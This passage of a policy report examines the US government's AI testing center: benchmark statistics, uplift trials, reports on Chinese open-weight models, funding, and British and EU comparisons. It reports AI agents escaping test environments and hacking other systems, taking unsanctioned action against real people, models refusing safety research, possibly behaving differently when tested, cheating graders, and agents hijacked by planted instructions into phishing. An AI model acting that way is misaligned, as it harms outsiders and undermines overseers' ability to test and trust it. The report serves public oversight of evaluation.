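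The public has no good baseline for judging whether cooperation has changed. NIST did not break down its May 2026 total of more than 40 evaluations by developer, time before release or whether the safeguards were on. The Center could publish such totals for the periods before and after June 12 without naming companies or revealing test results.

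## What a test result shows

Even when a developer cooperates fully with the Center, test results support only some claims. A measurement estimates how much of some property a product has, such as how often a face recognition program mistakes one person for another. A conformity check establishes whether a product meets written requirements. Neither is enough to judge whether a product is safe, because that also requires deciding which harms count and how much risk is acceptable in a particular use. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating AI safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

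NIST has tested face recognition software and overseen checks on encryption products for decades. Both programs are well regarded, and they largely leave judgments about safety to others.

### Face recognition

Developers who want NIST to test their face recognition software send it as a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST runs it on photographs that the developers have never seen, so they cannot tune the program to the test. Developers must also let NIST publish the results.

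Face recognition software scores how similar two photographs are. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the software treats the two faces as the same person. It can falsely match two different people or miss a match between two photographs of the same person. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed ones.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured how rates of false matches and missed matches varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police mugshots, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

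In the immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

A factor of 100 means that software that wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of strangers from one group could, at the same threshold, wrongly match one in 100 pairs from another. This difference had not appeared in most academic studies because they compared groups at equal rates of false matches, although real systems nearly always use one threshold for everyone.

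The harm from a false match depends on the use. It might let a stranger through a security checkpoint or lead to a false accusation. When police software always returns the 50 most similar faces, differences in false-match rates hardly matter, because the outcome depends on the officer who looks through the list. Grother and colleagues measured a very large difference between groups, but noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference was tolerable in any use of biometrics.

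People could therefore draw different conclusions from the same data. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasized that the most accurate systems had "undetectable" differences and questioned claims of inherent bias, while NIST emphasized that most algorithms did have differences. Both claims had some support, but the undetectable differences were in false matches by certain programs that search a whole database, and the trade group's summary made them sound more general. A buyer needs the result for the one algorithm it plans to use. Grother and colleagues supplied more than 1,200 pages of charts for this purpose and declined to average across algorithms, which they likened to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

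NIST's test covered 99 developers, but buyers could not look up results for Amazon's Rekognition, which the company had marketed to police. Amazon had not submitted it and said that a cloud service did not suit the test. When participation is voluntary, even a broad and careful test can omit the product that people are arguing about.

Three months after the study, Washington State passed a law requiring companies that sell face recognition to state and local agencies there to allow independent tests of their systems, including tests for unfair differences between groups. NIST also added demographic results to its regular reports. Grother and colleagues had noticed that developers in NIST's tests competed mainly to reduce missed matches, and planned to report results in a way that would push developers toward equal rates of false matches across groups. It is hard to tell how much the study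 made algorithms fairer, since their accuracy was improving anyway.

### Encryption modules

The chip or software that does a product's encrypting is called a module. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules certified under FIPS 140, one of NIST's binding standards. The vendor pays a private, NIST-accredited laboratory to test the module. The laboratory checks, for example, that the module uses approved algorithms, gives the correct output for known inputs, tests itself when it starts and can erase its secret keys. NIST and its Canadian partner agency then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

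The two governments have issued roughly 5,000 certificates since 1995, far more than NIST's staff could have managed without private laboratories. But the government's review has become a bottleneck, and in recent years vendors have often waited more than a year for it. A certificate also covers only a particular version of a module, so when an update repairs a flaw, an agency may have to choose between a certified version with a known weakness and a repaired one still awaiting certification.

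In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that a certified product could be insecure from the start. The German company Infineon made chips that generated keys for RSA, whose security depends on keeping two large prime numbers secret. To save time, Infineon's code chose primes with a particular structure. That structure let the researchers work out many of the secret primes from the public key, using a method Don Coppersmith had published in the 1990s. Products containing the code had passed both FIPS 140 and an international certification. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

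The keys were the right length and worked correctly, so a laboratory checking that the chip functioned as specified had little chance of noticing the flaw. The researchers got their first clue by comparing very large numbers of keys from different products. An essay in Corporate Compliance Insights about one of NIST's AI drafts makes the general point that an organization can get very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

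A FIPS 140 certificate is still useful because laboratories catch ordinary mistakes, such as a wrongly programmed algorithm, which are probably more common than subtle flaws like Infineon's. But it is evidence only about the requirements that someone thought to write. Nobody has yet written such requirements for frontier models, so the Center's tests are measurements, like those of face recognition.

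### Thirty tasks out of fifty

Many of the Center's measurements are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can usually grade. The Center's January 2026 draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the purpose, run it, and report the results. NIST says benchmarks cannot meet every objective but considers them particularly useful when a tester is short of time, expertise or money.

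Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks, or 60 percent. The usual formula for the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share solved and *n* is the number of tasks. Here the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is roughly twice that, or 14 points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent.

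A model that scores 70 percent may not be better than one that scores 60 percent. If each model took a separate set of 50 tasks, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 19 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would require around 175 tasks per model.

Giving both models the same 50 tasks makes the comparison fairer, because neither can get easier ones by luck. But suppose one model solved 30 tasks and its rival solved the same 30 and five more. If the models were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and five tosses all come out the same way one time in 16. This suggests the rival is better, but most scientists would want stronger evidence.

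The meaning of the 14-point margin depends on the question being asked. In February the Center and another NIST laboratory published NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that publication's distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific tasks in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider class of tasks they represent.

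If only these 50 tasks matter, the simple margin of error is usually too wide, because the only uncertainty comes from the model giving different answers on different runs. A model that solves the same 30 tasks every time has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 60 percent, with no margin. If the model instead had a 60 percent chance of solving each task, a tester could reduce the margin from 14 points to about 4 by running each task ten times.

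Testers who want to measure hacking ability in general face a further uncertainty, because a different 50 tasks might have been easier or harder. The simple margin of 14 points already includes this uncertainty. Repeating the same 50 tasks cannot remove it. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while it remains unclear which is better at the wider class of tasks.

Even this margin assumes that the 50 tasks resemble a random sample of the class. If they came from student competitions, the results might be a poor guide to how well a model could attack a power company's old equipment, and no formula would reveal the problem. NIST prefers a more elaborate statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method usually gives narrower margins but requires more assumptions. When NIST applied it to results from 22 AI models, the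 difficulty labels that people had given a set of science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Testers who pick tasks that seem hard may therefore be wrong about what is hard for a model.

A single percentage can also conceal unreliable performance. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes tests of 14 frontier models in which the researchers ran each task five times. The same AI agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make it fail. Reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. The researchers wanted NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft discussed them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

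The proposal is also right for dangerous capabilities, though for a different reason. A bank that lets an agent move money needs the agent to succeed nearly every time, but someone using a model to break into the bank may need it to succeed only once. A model with an average score of 10 percent could therefore still be a threat to the bank.

A score can also rise because a model finds the answer online or exploits a mistake in the grading. NIST warns that such cheating makes a measurement less useful for decisions about using a model in practice, and that models may find new ways to cheat as they get better at solving problems. It advises testers to close loopholes in the tasks and to read the records of what the model did, with help from AI tools when there are too many to read. The Princeton researchers also wanted testers to publish these records, which would let outsiders check for cheating,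 though for a hacking test that could mean publishing working attacks.

### A platform with hidden data

In July 2026, NIST launched a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which works much like the face recognition tests (NIST, 2026). NIST's testing division runs the platform, not the Center. Some participants supply data and a task, and others supply models. NIST runs the models on data that the model developers cannot see, and it plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty for every model.

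The platform opened with three tests and results from one model. The tests concern quantum dots (tiny structures used in some quantum computers), genomic data and events in video. NIST hopes to add hundreds more, but how quickly depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a report is not a product endorsement.

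The hidden data guard against models that have trained on the answers, but none of the first three tests measures a dangerous capability. The Center could still use the platform as a neutral place to work out how outsiders should supply tests and how NIST should report uncertainty. A company would probably accept a disappointing score on video events more readily than one on biological weapons.

### How much a model adds

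A benchmark measures a model's abilities, but people usually worry about what someone could do with the model. On November 24, 2026, the Center released NIST SP 2400-801, its draft on measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives. A model that gives correct instructions anyone could find in a textbook may score high on a benchmark but provide almost no uplift.

The most direct way to measure uplift is to assign people at random to work with or without the model, then compare how far they get. The result depends on who takes part, how long they have, what else they may use and what counts as success. A model might help beginners a lot and experts hardly at all, or the reverse, so participants should be chosen to match the attackers the government is worried about.

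*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison is clean, but it measures what the newer model adds over the older one, not over having no AI. That may be the more relevant number for a release decision, because a would-be attacker already has the older model. But if each new model adds a little to the last, every comparison could look reassuring while the total increase over having no AI becomes large.

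Uplift results also go out of date. In 2025 a trial by the research group Active Site found little sign that AI models helped novices with laboratory work involving viruses. One explanation was that such work takes practical skill that nobody can learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 did better on the same kinds of question.

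Novices might still fail with better advice, and only another trial could show whether they would. But because the advice in the first trial was bad, their failure does not prove that text cannot teach laboratory skills, and the result may not hold for a better model. Testers should therefore try to find out why a model failed as well as whether it did.

### Whether standard tests come too late

Critics argue that a standard method will always concern the previous danger, because it takes time to write down, agree and repeat. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) supports their case, reporting that the international network of government testers dates from 2024 and finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) covers only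 automated evaluations, although some of the most worrying questions concern what people do with a model over days or weeks.

A fixed test also encourages people to prepare for it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected when an official emissions test was running and cut pollution only during the test. The test was repeatable, but for years its results did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

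A test that others cannot repeat persuades only people who already trust the tester. If a skilled employee of the Center spends a week with a model and comes away alarmed, the developer can say that the employee misunderstood what happened, and a commerce secretary who wants the model released can agree. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. In the AD-X2 affair, the bureau's chemists could repeat MIT's experiments, which helped the bureau.

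Each side is right about a different kind of finding. Someone who discovers a new danger can convince others without a standard method, as long as those others can repeat the work. Anthropic could check what Amazon's researchers had found in June without an official test, by trying the same task on other models.

A tester can support a finding that a model is *not* dangerous only by pointing to its method. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. A model with a 5 percent success rate would still produce that result about one time in 13, so the tester cannot rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, someone who made another 50 attempts would have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the tester tried as skillfully as an attacker would, which outsiders can judge only if the tester describes what it did.

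The delay in agreeing on standards is therefore most harmful when officials use an old test to reassure people about a new model. NIST's ARIA program already goes beyond fixed tests by combining benchmarks with deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave and with trials involving ordinary users. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki expects the human testers to reveal effects that nobody knew about in advance.

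The Center could recommend both fixed and open-ended testing in its guidance. Part of every evaluation would follow a fixed procedure, so that results could be compared across models and laboratories. In the rest, testers would look for whatever worried them, provided they recorded enough for others to reproduce their findings. If a new danger turned up often enough, the Center could add a test for it to the fixed procedure.

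## How deeply the government has tested frontier models

Testers can look for whatever worries them only in the parts of a model they can reach. A government tester's access can have five depths:

1. Public interface. The tester sends the model questions, as any customer can, and sees the answers.
2. Early access. The tester does this before release, while the developer can still easily change something.
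3. Reduced safeguards. The developer switches off the filters around the model, or supplies a version that refuses less. Without this, a tester often can't tell a model that won't do a task from one that can't.
4. The model's internals. The tester reads the reasoning the model writes before it answers, examines or retrains the weights, or learns how the developer trained it.
5. Work inside the company. Evaluators sit with the developer's engineers and follow a model through its training.

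A tester doesn't always get these kinds of access in order. The Center had the weights of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's open-weight models without having had early access to them.

| Model | The Center's access | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1, 2024 | Before release | Technical reports with Britain |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Open weights | An account of a trial run |
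| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, 2025 | Open weights | A full report |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025 | Open weights | A short summary |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Open weights | A summary with methods |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 | Open weights | A full report |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | After release, before the weights came out | A preliminary report with Britain |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | After release; weights followed two weeks later | An evaluation |
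| Other unreleased American models | Before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Almost nothing |

No public record shows the Center's evaluators working inside a company or examining the weights of a closed American model. The closest arrangement on record is Anthropic's promise in June 2026 to lend the Center technical staff.

### The joint tests of late 2024

Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. Four weeks later the Center and its British counterpart published their test results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The two institutes mostly ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biology, hacking, software and the model's safeguards. The Center used another AI model to judge the answers in its safeguard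 tests, according to the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, read the biology and safeguard results as alarming. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* found "significant shortcomings" in both and highlighted how well the model did once testers gave it bioinformatics tools. Anthropic had already released the model by then, so public debate about the findings came too late to affect the release.

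The second test, of OpenAI's o1, covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) states that the institutes tested "a version of" o1 during "a limited period of pre-deployment access". A developer can keep changing a model after handing over a version for testing. These two models appear to be the only unreleased American models on which the Center has published a report.

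That autumn the Center also ran a trial with the British and Singaporean institutes on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model. NIST conceded that the benchmarks were old and probably too easy, but the three governments wanted practice at running the same test together. Their experts met weekly for about two months to run it.

CyberScoop reported that the partnership with OpenAI later grew to include attacking the company's AI agents to look for weaknesses, and that OpenAI credited NIST with insights into two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed. This is one of the few public cases in which the Center's testing clearly made a released American product safer, and the Center did it without having to compel OpenAI to cooperate.

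### DeepSeek and the secretary's announcement

The Center's next big report, released on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

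DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, an attack known as agent hijacking. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

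The announcement can be criticized for mixing measurement with trade policy. Commerce Secretary Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also promotes American exports and controls chip sales to China. The report included download counts for Chinese models, which matter to a competitor but don't show whether the models are safe.

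The design also had a political slant. The Center tested how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, and DeepSeek's models repeated them four times as often as the American models. This is useful to a newsroom considering DeepSeek, but it can't show which models are politically more reliable in general, because NIST's announcement describes no similar test for false claims favored by any other government.

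The Center's defenders can reply that the AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and that Lutnick's list of tasks included measuring the adoption of foreign AI. By that account, the staff did the job they were given, but the job itself mixes the two. A better reply is that anyone can download DeepSeek's models and rerun the public benchmarks.

The Center's later reports also make it harder to believe that it adjusts its numbers to fit the policy. They did not quote the secretary, and some of their findings were awkward for him. In April 2026, the Center compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its headline finding on cost from the previous autumn.

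### How far behind is a Chinese model?

After a short evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the Center began reporting its results as a time lag behind American models. It estimates each model's overall ability from the tasks the model solves, then finds when an American model first reached the same level.

By this method, V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures put it only two months behind. CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of tests, since V4 Pro did worse on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which were not public. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail.

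On the Center's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

The gap behind this average varied widely by subject. The two models scored 97 and 100 percent on a school mathematics contest, but 32 and 71 percent on hacking puzzles. The Center estimated DeepSeek's 32 percent from a subset of the puzzles. The eight-month lag therefore depends a good deal on which subjects the tester includes and how it weights them. The Center weighted its five subjects equally, which is reasonable, but other choices would be reasonable too.

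### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of the 2026 reports. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and about level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. It was closer to the frontier on hacking, where it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
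|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21 | no score | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39 | 32 (estimate) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| School mathematics contest (SMT) | 98 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 95 |

The Center also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that simply asked it to build attacks on real software flaws. The second result matters more because an attacker has no reason to announce a bad purpose. On sensitive biology questions, the model complied more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

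For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer filters switched off. It did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into those models, or GLM-5.2's, which anyone with the weights can strip out. CAISI therefore called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The American scores also need caution because they describe versions that ordinary customers cannot use, whereas an attacker can download GLM-5.2 in full.

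British testers got a similar result on hacking using different tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. This agreement is good evidence for the Center's figure because the British institute does not answer to the US commerce secretary.

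The Center later evaluated GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave outside testers two weeks to find problems while the developer could still withhold the weights, a chance they seldom get with an open-weight model.

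### Kimi K3 in a week

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British institute and the Center published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. They called the results preliminary and said they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test that simulated an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished it in six or seven.

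The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. They also noted that nobody was defending the simulated network, that setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and that the designers had deliberately left a way through. With only ten attempts, the model's one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

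Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best American models did so on about 20 of 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in the same assessment, compared with 21 percent in the Center's own report two weeks earlier. That gap is nearly three times the standard error in the earlier report, so a difference in set-up is a more likely cause than chance. The gap is small compared with the one between GLM-5.2 and the American models, but it would matter for a model close to an official threshold.

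### The tests nobody can read

The Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its public reports covered about eight of them, even counting every named model separately, and only two of those were of unreleased American models. The unpublished evaluations could be much deeper than anything described so far, or they could be mostly quick benchmark runs. The public cannot tell which, and became less likely to find out when publication reportedly stopped in June.

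The public has still learned something about American models from the reports on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Mythos Preview with its outer filters off, the kind of figure a report on Mythos Preview would contain. These reports include American models for comparison, so readers see them mainly where they come out ahead. If the Center can safely publish that Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on building browser attacks, secrecy alone hardly explains why it could not publish a short report on the model itself.

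Some of the unpublished work is probably classified, since the May agreements provide for classified testing and for evaluators from other agencies, who join through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The GLM-5.2 report shows why the Center needs these partners. Its biology test measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, "not accuracy". A detailed answer about a pathogen might be entirely wrong, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell. For nuclear weapons, those people are largely government scientists with clearances, and their questions and answers are secret. A classified test can therefore establish that a model is dangerous, while a public one establishes only that it will answer in detail.

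Agencies that share testers may not share access to models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger budget for the Center, reports that CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

### What the money buys

The Center has a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, on top of the $10 million a year that ABC News reported. IFP counts half of the loan toward fiscal year 2026, which puts that year's budget closer to $15 million. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. IFP thinks the Center needs $84 million to do everything the Action Plan assigns it.

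IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the Center spent nothing on computers, contractors or travel, so its technical staff is probably smaller. They have to cover hacking, biology, foreign models and standards, and also receive visitors who want to know what they found.

Computing power may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. In the British tests, one run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs cost about $850. Newer models can cost more, and a serious attempt to retrain a model would cost far more. Still, IFP sets aside only 8 percent of its staff and overhead costs for computing. The main expense is staff who can build a realistic test and read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it succeeded without cheating.

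The Center's results suggest that its tests will need replacing sooner than IFP expects. IFP expects most of the test-building to come first, and says finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates." But on four of the nine benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report, every model listed scored above 90 percent, so those tests can barely separate a Chinese open-weight model from the best American one. The best models also already finish the 32-step attack most of the time. If the test-building team disbanded after its first set, the Center would soon have few useful tests left to run.

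### Days, weeks and models that notice

The open-weight reports show roughly how long testing takes when access is no obstacle. The Center finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, and NIST published it nine days later. The two institutes needed a week for the much narrower work on Kimi K3. If a developer gave the Center the full 30 days allowed under June's executive order, it could probably complete something like the GLM-5.2 report. In two or three days, it could rerun existing benchmarks and try known jailbreaks, but would have little time to investigate unexpected results.

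More computers shorten some of this work, because a tester can run a thousand tasks at once. They do little to speed up a single agent that works for hours, because each of its steps depends on the last. They also cannot shorten a trial in which people spend weeks attempting laboratory work with a model's help, or make a tester think of good ideas sooner.

More time also may not help if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. It might refuse more, or do worse than it could. A British case study published in April 2026 looked for this in four models and found that they could not reliably tell a test from real use. The study confirmed no case of a model sabotaging safety research, though two Claude models often refused to help with it, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis. These results are mildly reassuring about those four models, but later ones may be better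 at recognizing tests, and a simulated network with no defenders and a convenient way in gives them clues that it is a test.

More realistic tests carry their own risks. During a routine hacking evaluation, UK AISI found that its agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A tester that gives a capable agent realistic tools and many hours has to make sure the agent cannot reach real people or organisations, which takes more staff and time.

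### Access, money and science

The clearest drawback of voluntary access is that the Center appears to know less about the inner workings of a closed American model than about those of GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines and keep for as long as it liked. Developers also decide how many days the Center gets to test a model before release. Neither limit would change if Congress gave the Center $84 million, although a better-staffed Center might be able to negotiate for more access.

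With more money for staff, the Center could make more attempts at each long task, sooner replace benchmarks that are no longer useful, and have experts check whether biology answers are correct. It wouldn't need more access than it already has.

Other gaps are scientific. When a model stalls at step 11 of an attack, the British testers cannot always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Nobody has a reliable way to find a hidden backdoor, or to prove that a model behaved in a test as it would elsewhere. A subpoena would not solve these problems, though seeing a model's reasoning and weights would help researchers work on them.

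Limited access, which developers control, does not seem to explain most of the shallowness, because the Center's tests of open-weight models were shallow too. The Center had those models' weights and no developer to set a deadline, and it could have retrained them to bring out hidden abilities or remove their refusals. Its published 2026 reports instead describe benchmarks, jailbreak prompts and hijacking attempts, nearly all of which it could have run through an ordinary interface. If an American company handed over its weights and the Center's budget stayed the same, the Center would probably begin with much the same tests.

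## Which limits come from the standards mandate

The Center's lack of subpoena power cannot explain why its tests of freely downloadable models were shallow. Comparing the Center with arrangements that differ from it in one main respect can help show which of its other shortcomings come from its place in a standards agency. Britain's institute also lacks enforcement power but has much more money. The European Union's AI Office has legal power over developers. A White House accord leaves testing to auditors the companies choose, and three bills before Congress would let the government block a model. The comparisons are rough because the countries also differ in their politics and in how many leading developers they host.

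### Britain: more money, no more power

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a ministry that also promotes the technology industry. The institute is not a standards agency, but its legal position toward developers is similar to the Center's. It gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers, and it cannot fine a developer or stop a release.

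The agency still publishes more about closed American models, including refusals by two Claude models to help with safety research. There is no public sign that developers stopped working with the agency as a result.

The Center's silence about American models is therefore hard to blame on its lack of power, or on a need to keep developers happy, since the institute needs them just as much. The White House's reported instruction in June, and the habit that preceded it, explain the silence better. A British minister probably does have less to protect, because most of the leading developers are American (Google DeepMind, based in London, is a partial exception), but that is a political explanation unrelated to the standards mandate.

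The institute seems to have a similar kind of access to models as the Center. The two jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release in 2024. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had let the institute attack its safeguards against biological misuse with some of the defenses switched off. But the institute has about eight times the Center's budget, so it can pay more people to build long tests, such as the 32-step network attack, and to read what the models did in them. The larger budget probably explains part of the difference in how deeply the two test models.

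The institute's funding has not given it leverage over developers, who can still release a model after the institute publishes a worrying result. The institute could also lose access to models because of American policy, even if its own budget, staff and powers stayed the same. This could happen if the unpublished federal framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments, but Conner could not say whether it does.

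### Europe: legal power, little used so far

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is sufficient grounds for a fine.

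European lawmakers set developers' duties in the act, and independent experts drafted a code of practice that gives developers one way to show they meet those duties. Developers test their own models first. The Commission decides whether to investigate and punish, and a company it fines can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

In the first four months, the Commission seems to have used its new powers mainly to ask questions. The Next Web reported that by mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Each had disclosed that its AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model yet.

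Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers this kind of internal testing. The act mainly applies to models that a provider puts on the European market, and the provider needs no approval to do that. In the weeks before a release, voluntary agreements may therefore give the Center more access to a model than the Commission's powers give the AI Office.

It is too early to judge how those powers will affect cooperation. A developer that can be fined has reason to answer promptly, but also to have its lawyers write the answers. The Commission still faces political pressure despite its legal powers, because it negotiates trade with the United States and the Center's mission includes opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies.

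### Auditors whom the companies choose

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump announced on September 29, 2026, relies on private auditors instead of a government tester. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to maintain controls that keep their models behaving as intended and to have outside auditors check that the controls work. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". TechSpot noted that the companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

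The accord set no dates. On December 3 the six companies met the White House task force on AI, known as the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names several of the officials involved, none of them from NIST. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By then they will also announce how they plan to introduce controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to a White House statement (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, when the companies also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board reviewing compliance. Stan points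 out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor who starts in December may have no minimum standard to audit against until the company sets one in January. The company also picks the tester and decides what to do about the result. Nobody can sue it for breaking the accord itself, although the California attorney general could act if the company had made the same promise in its state safety framework.

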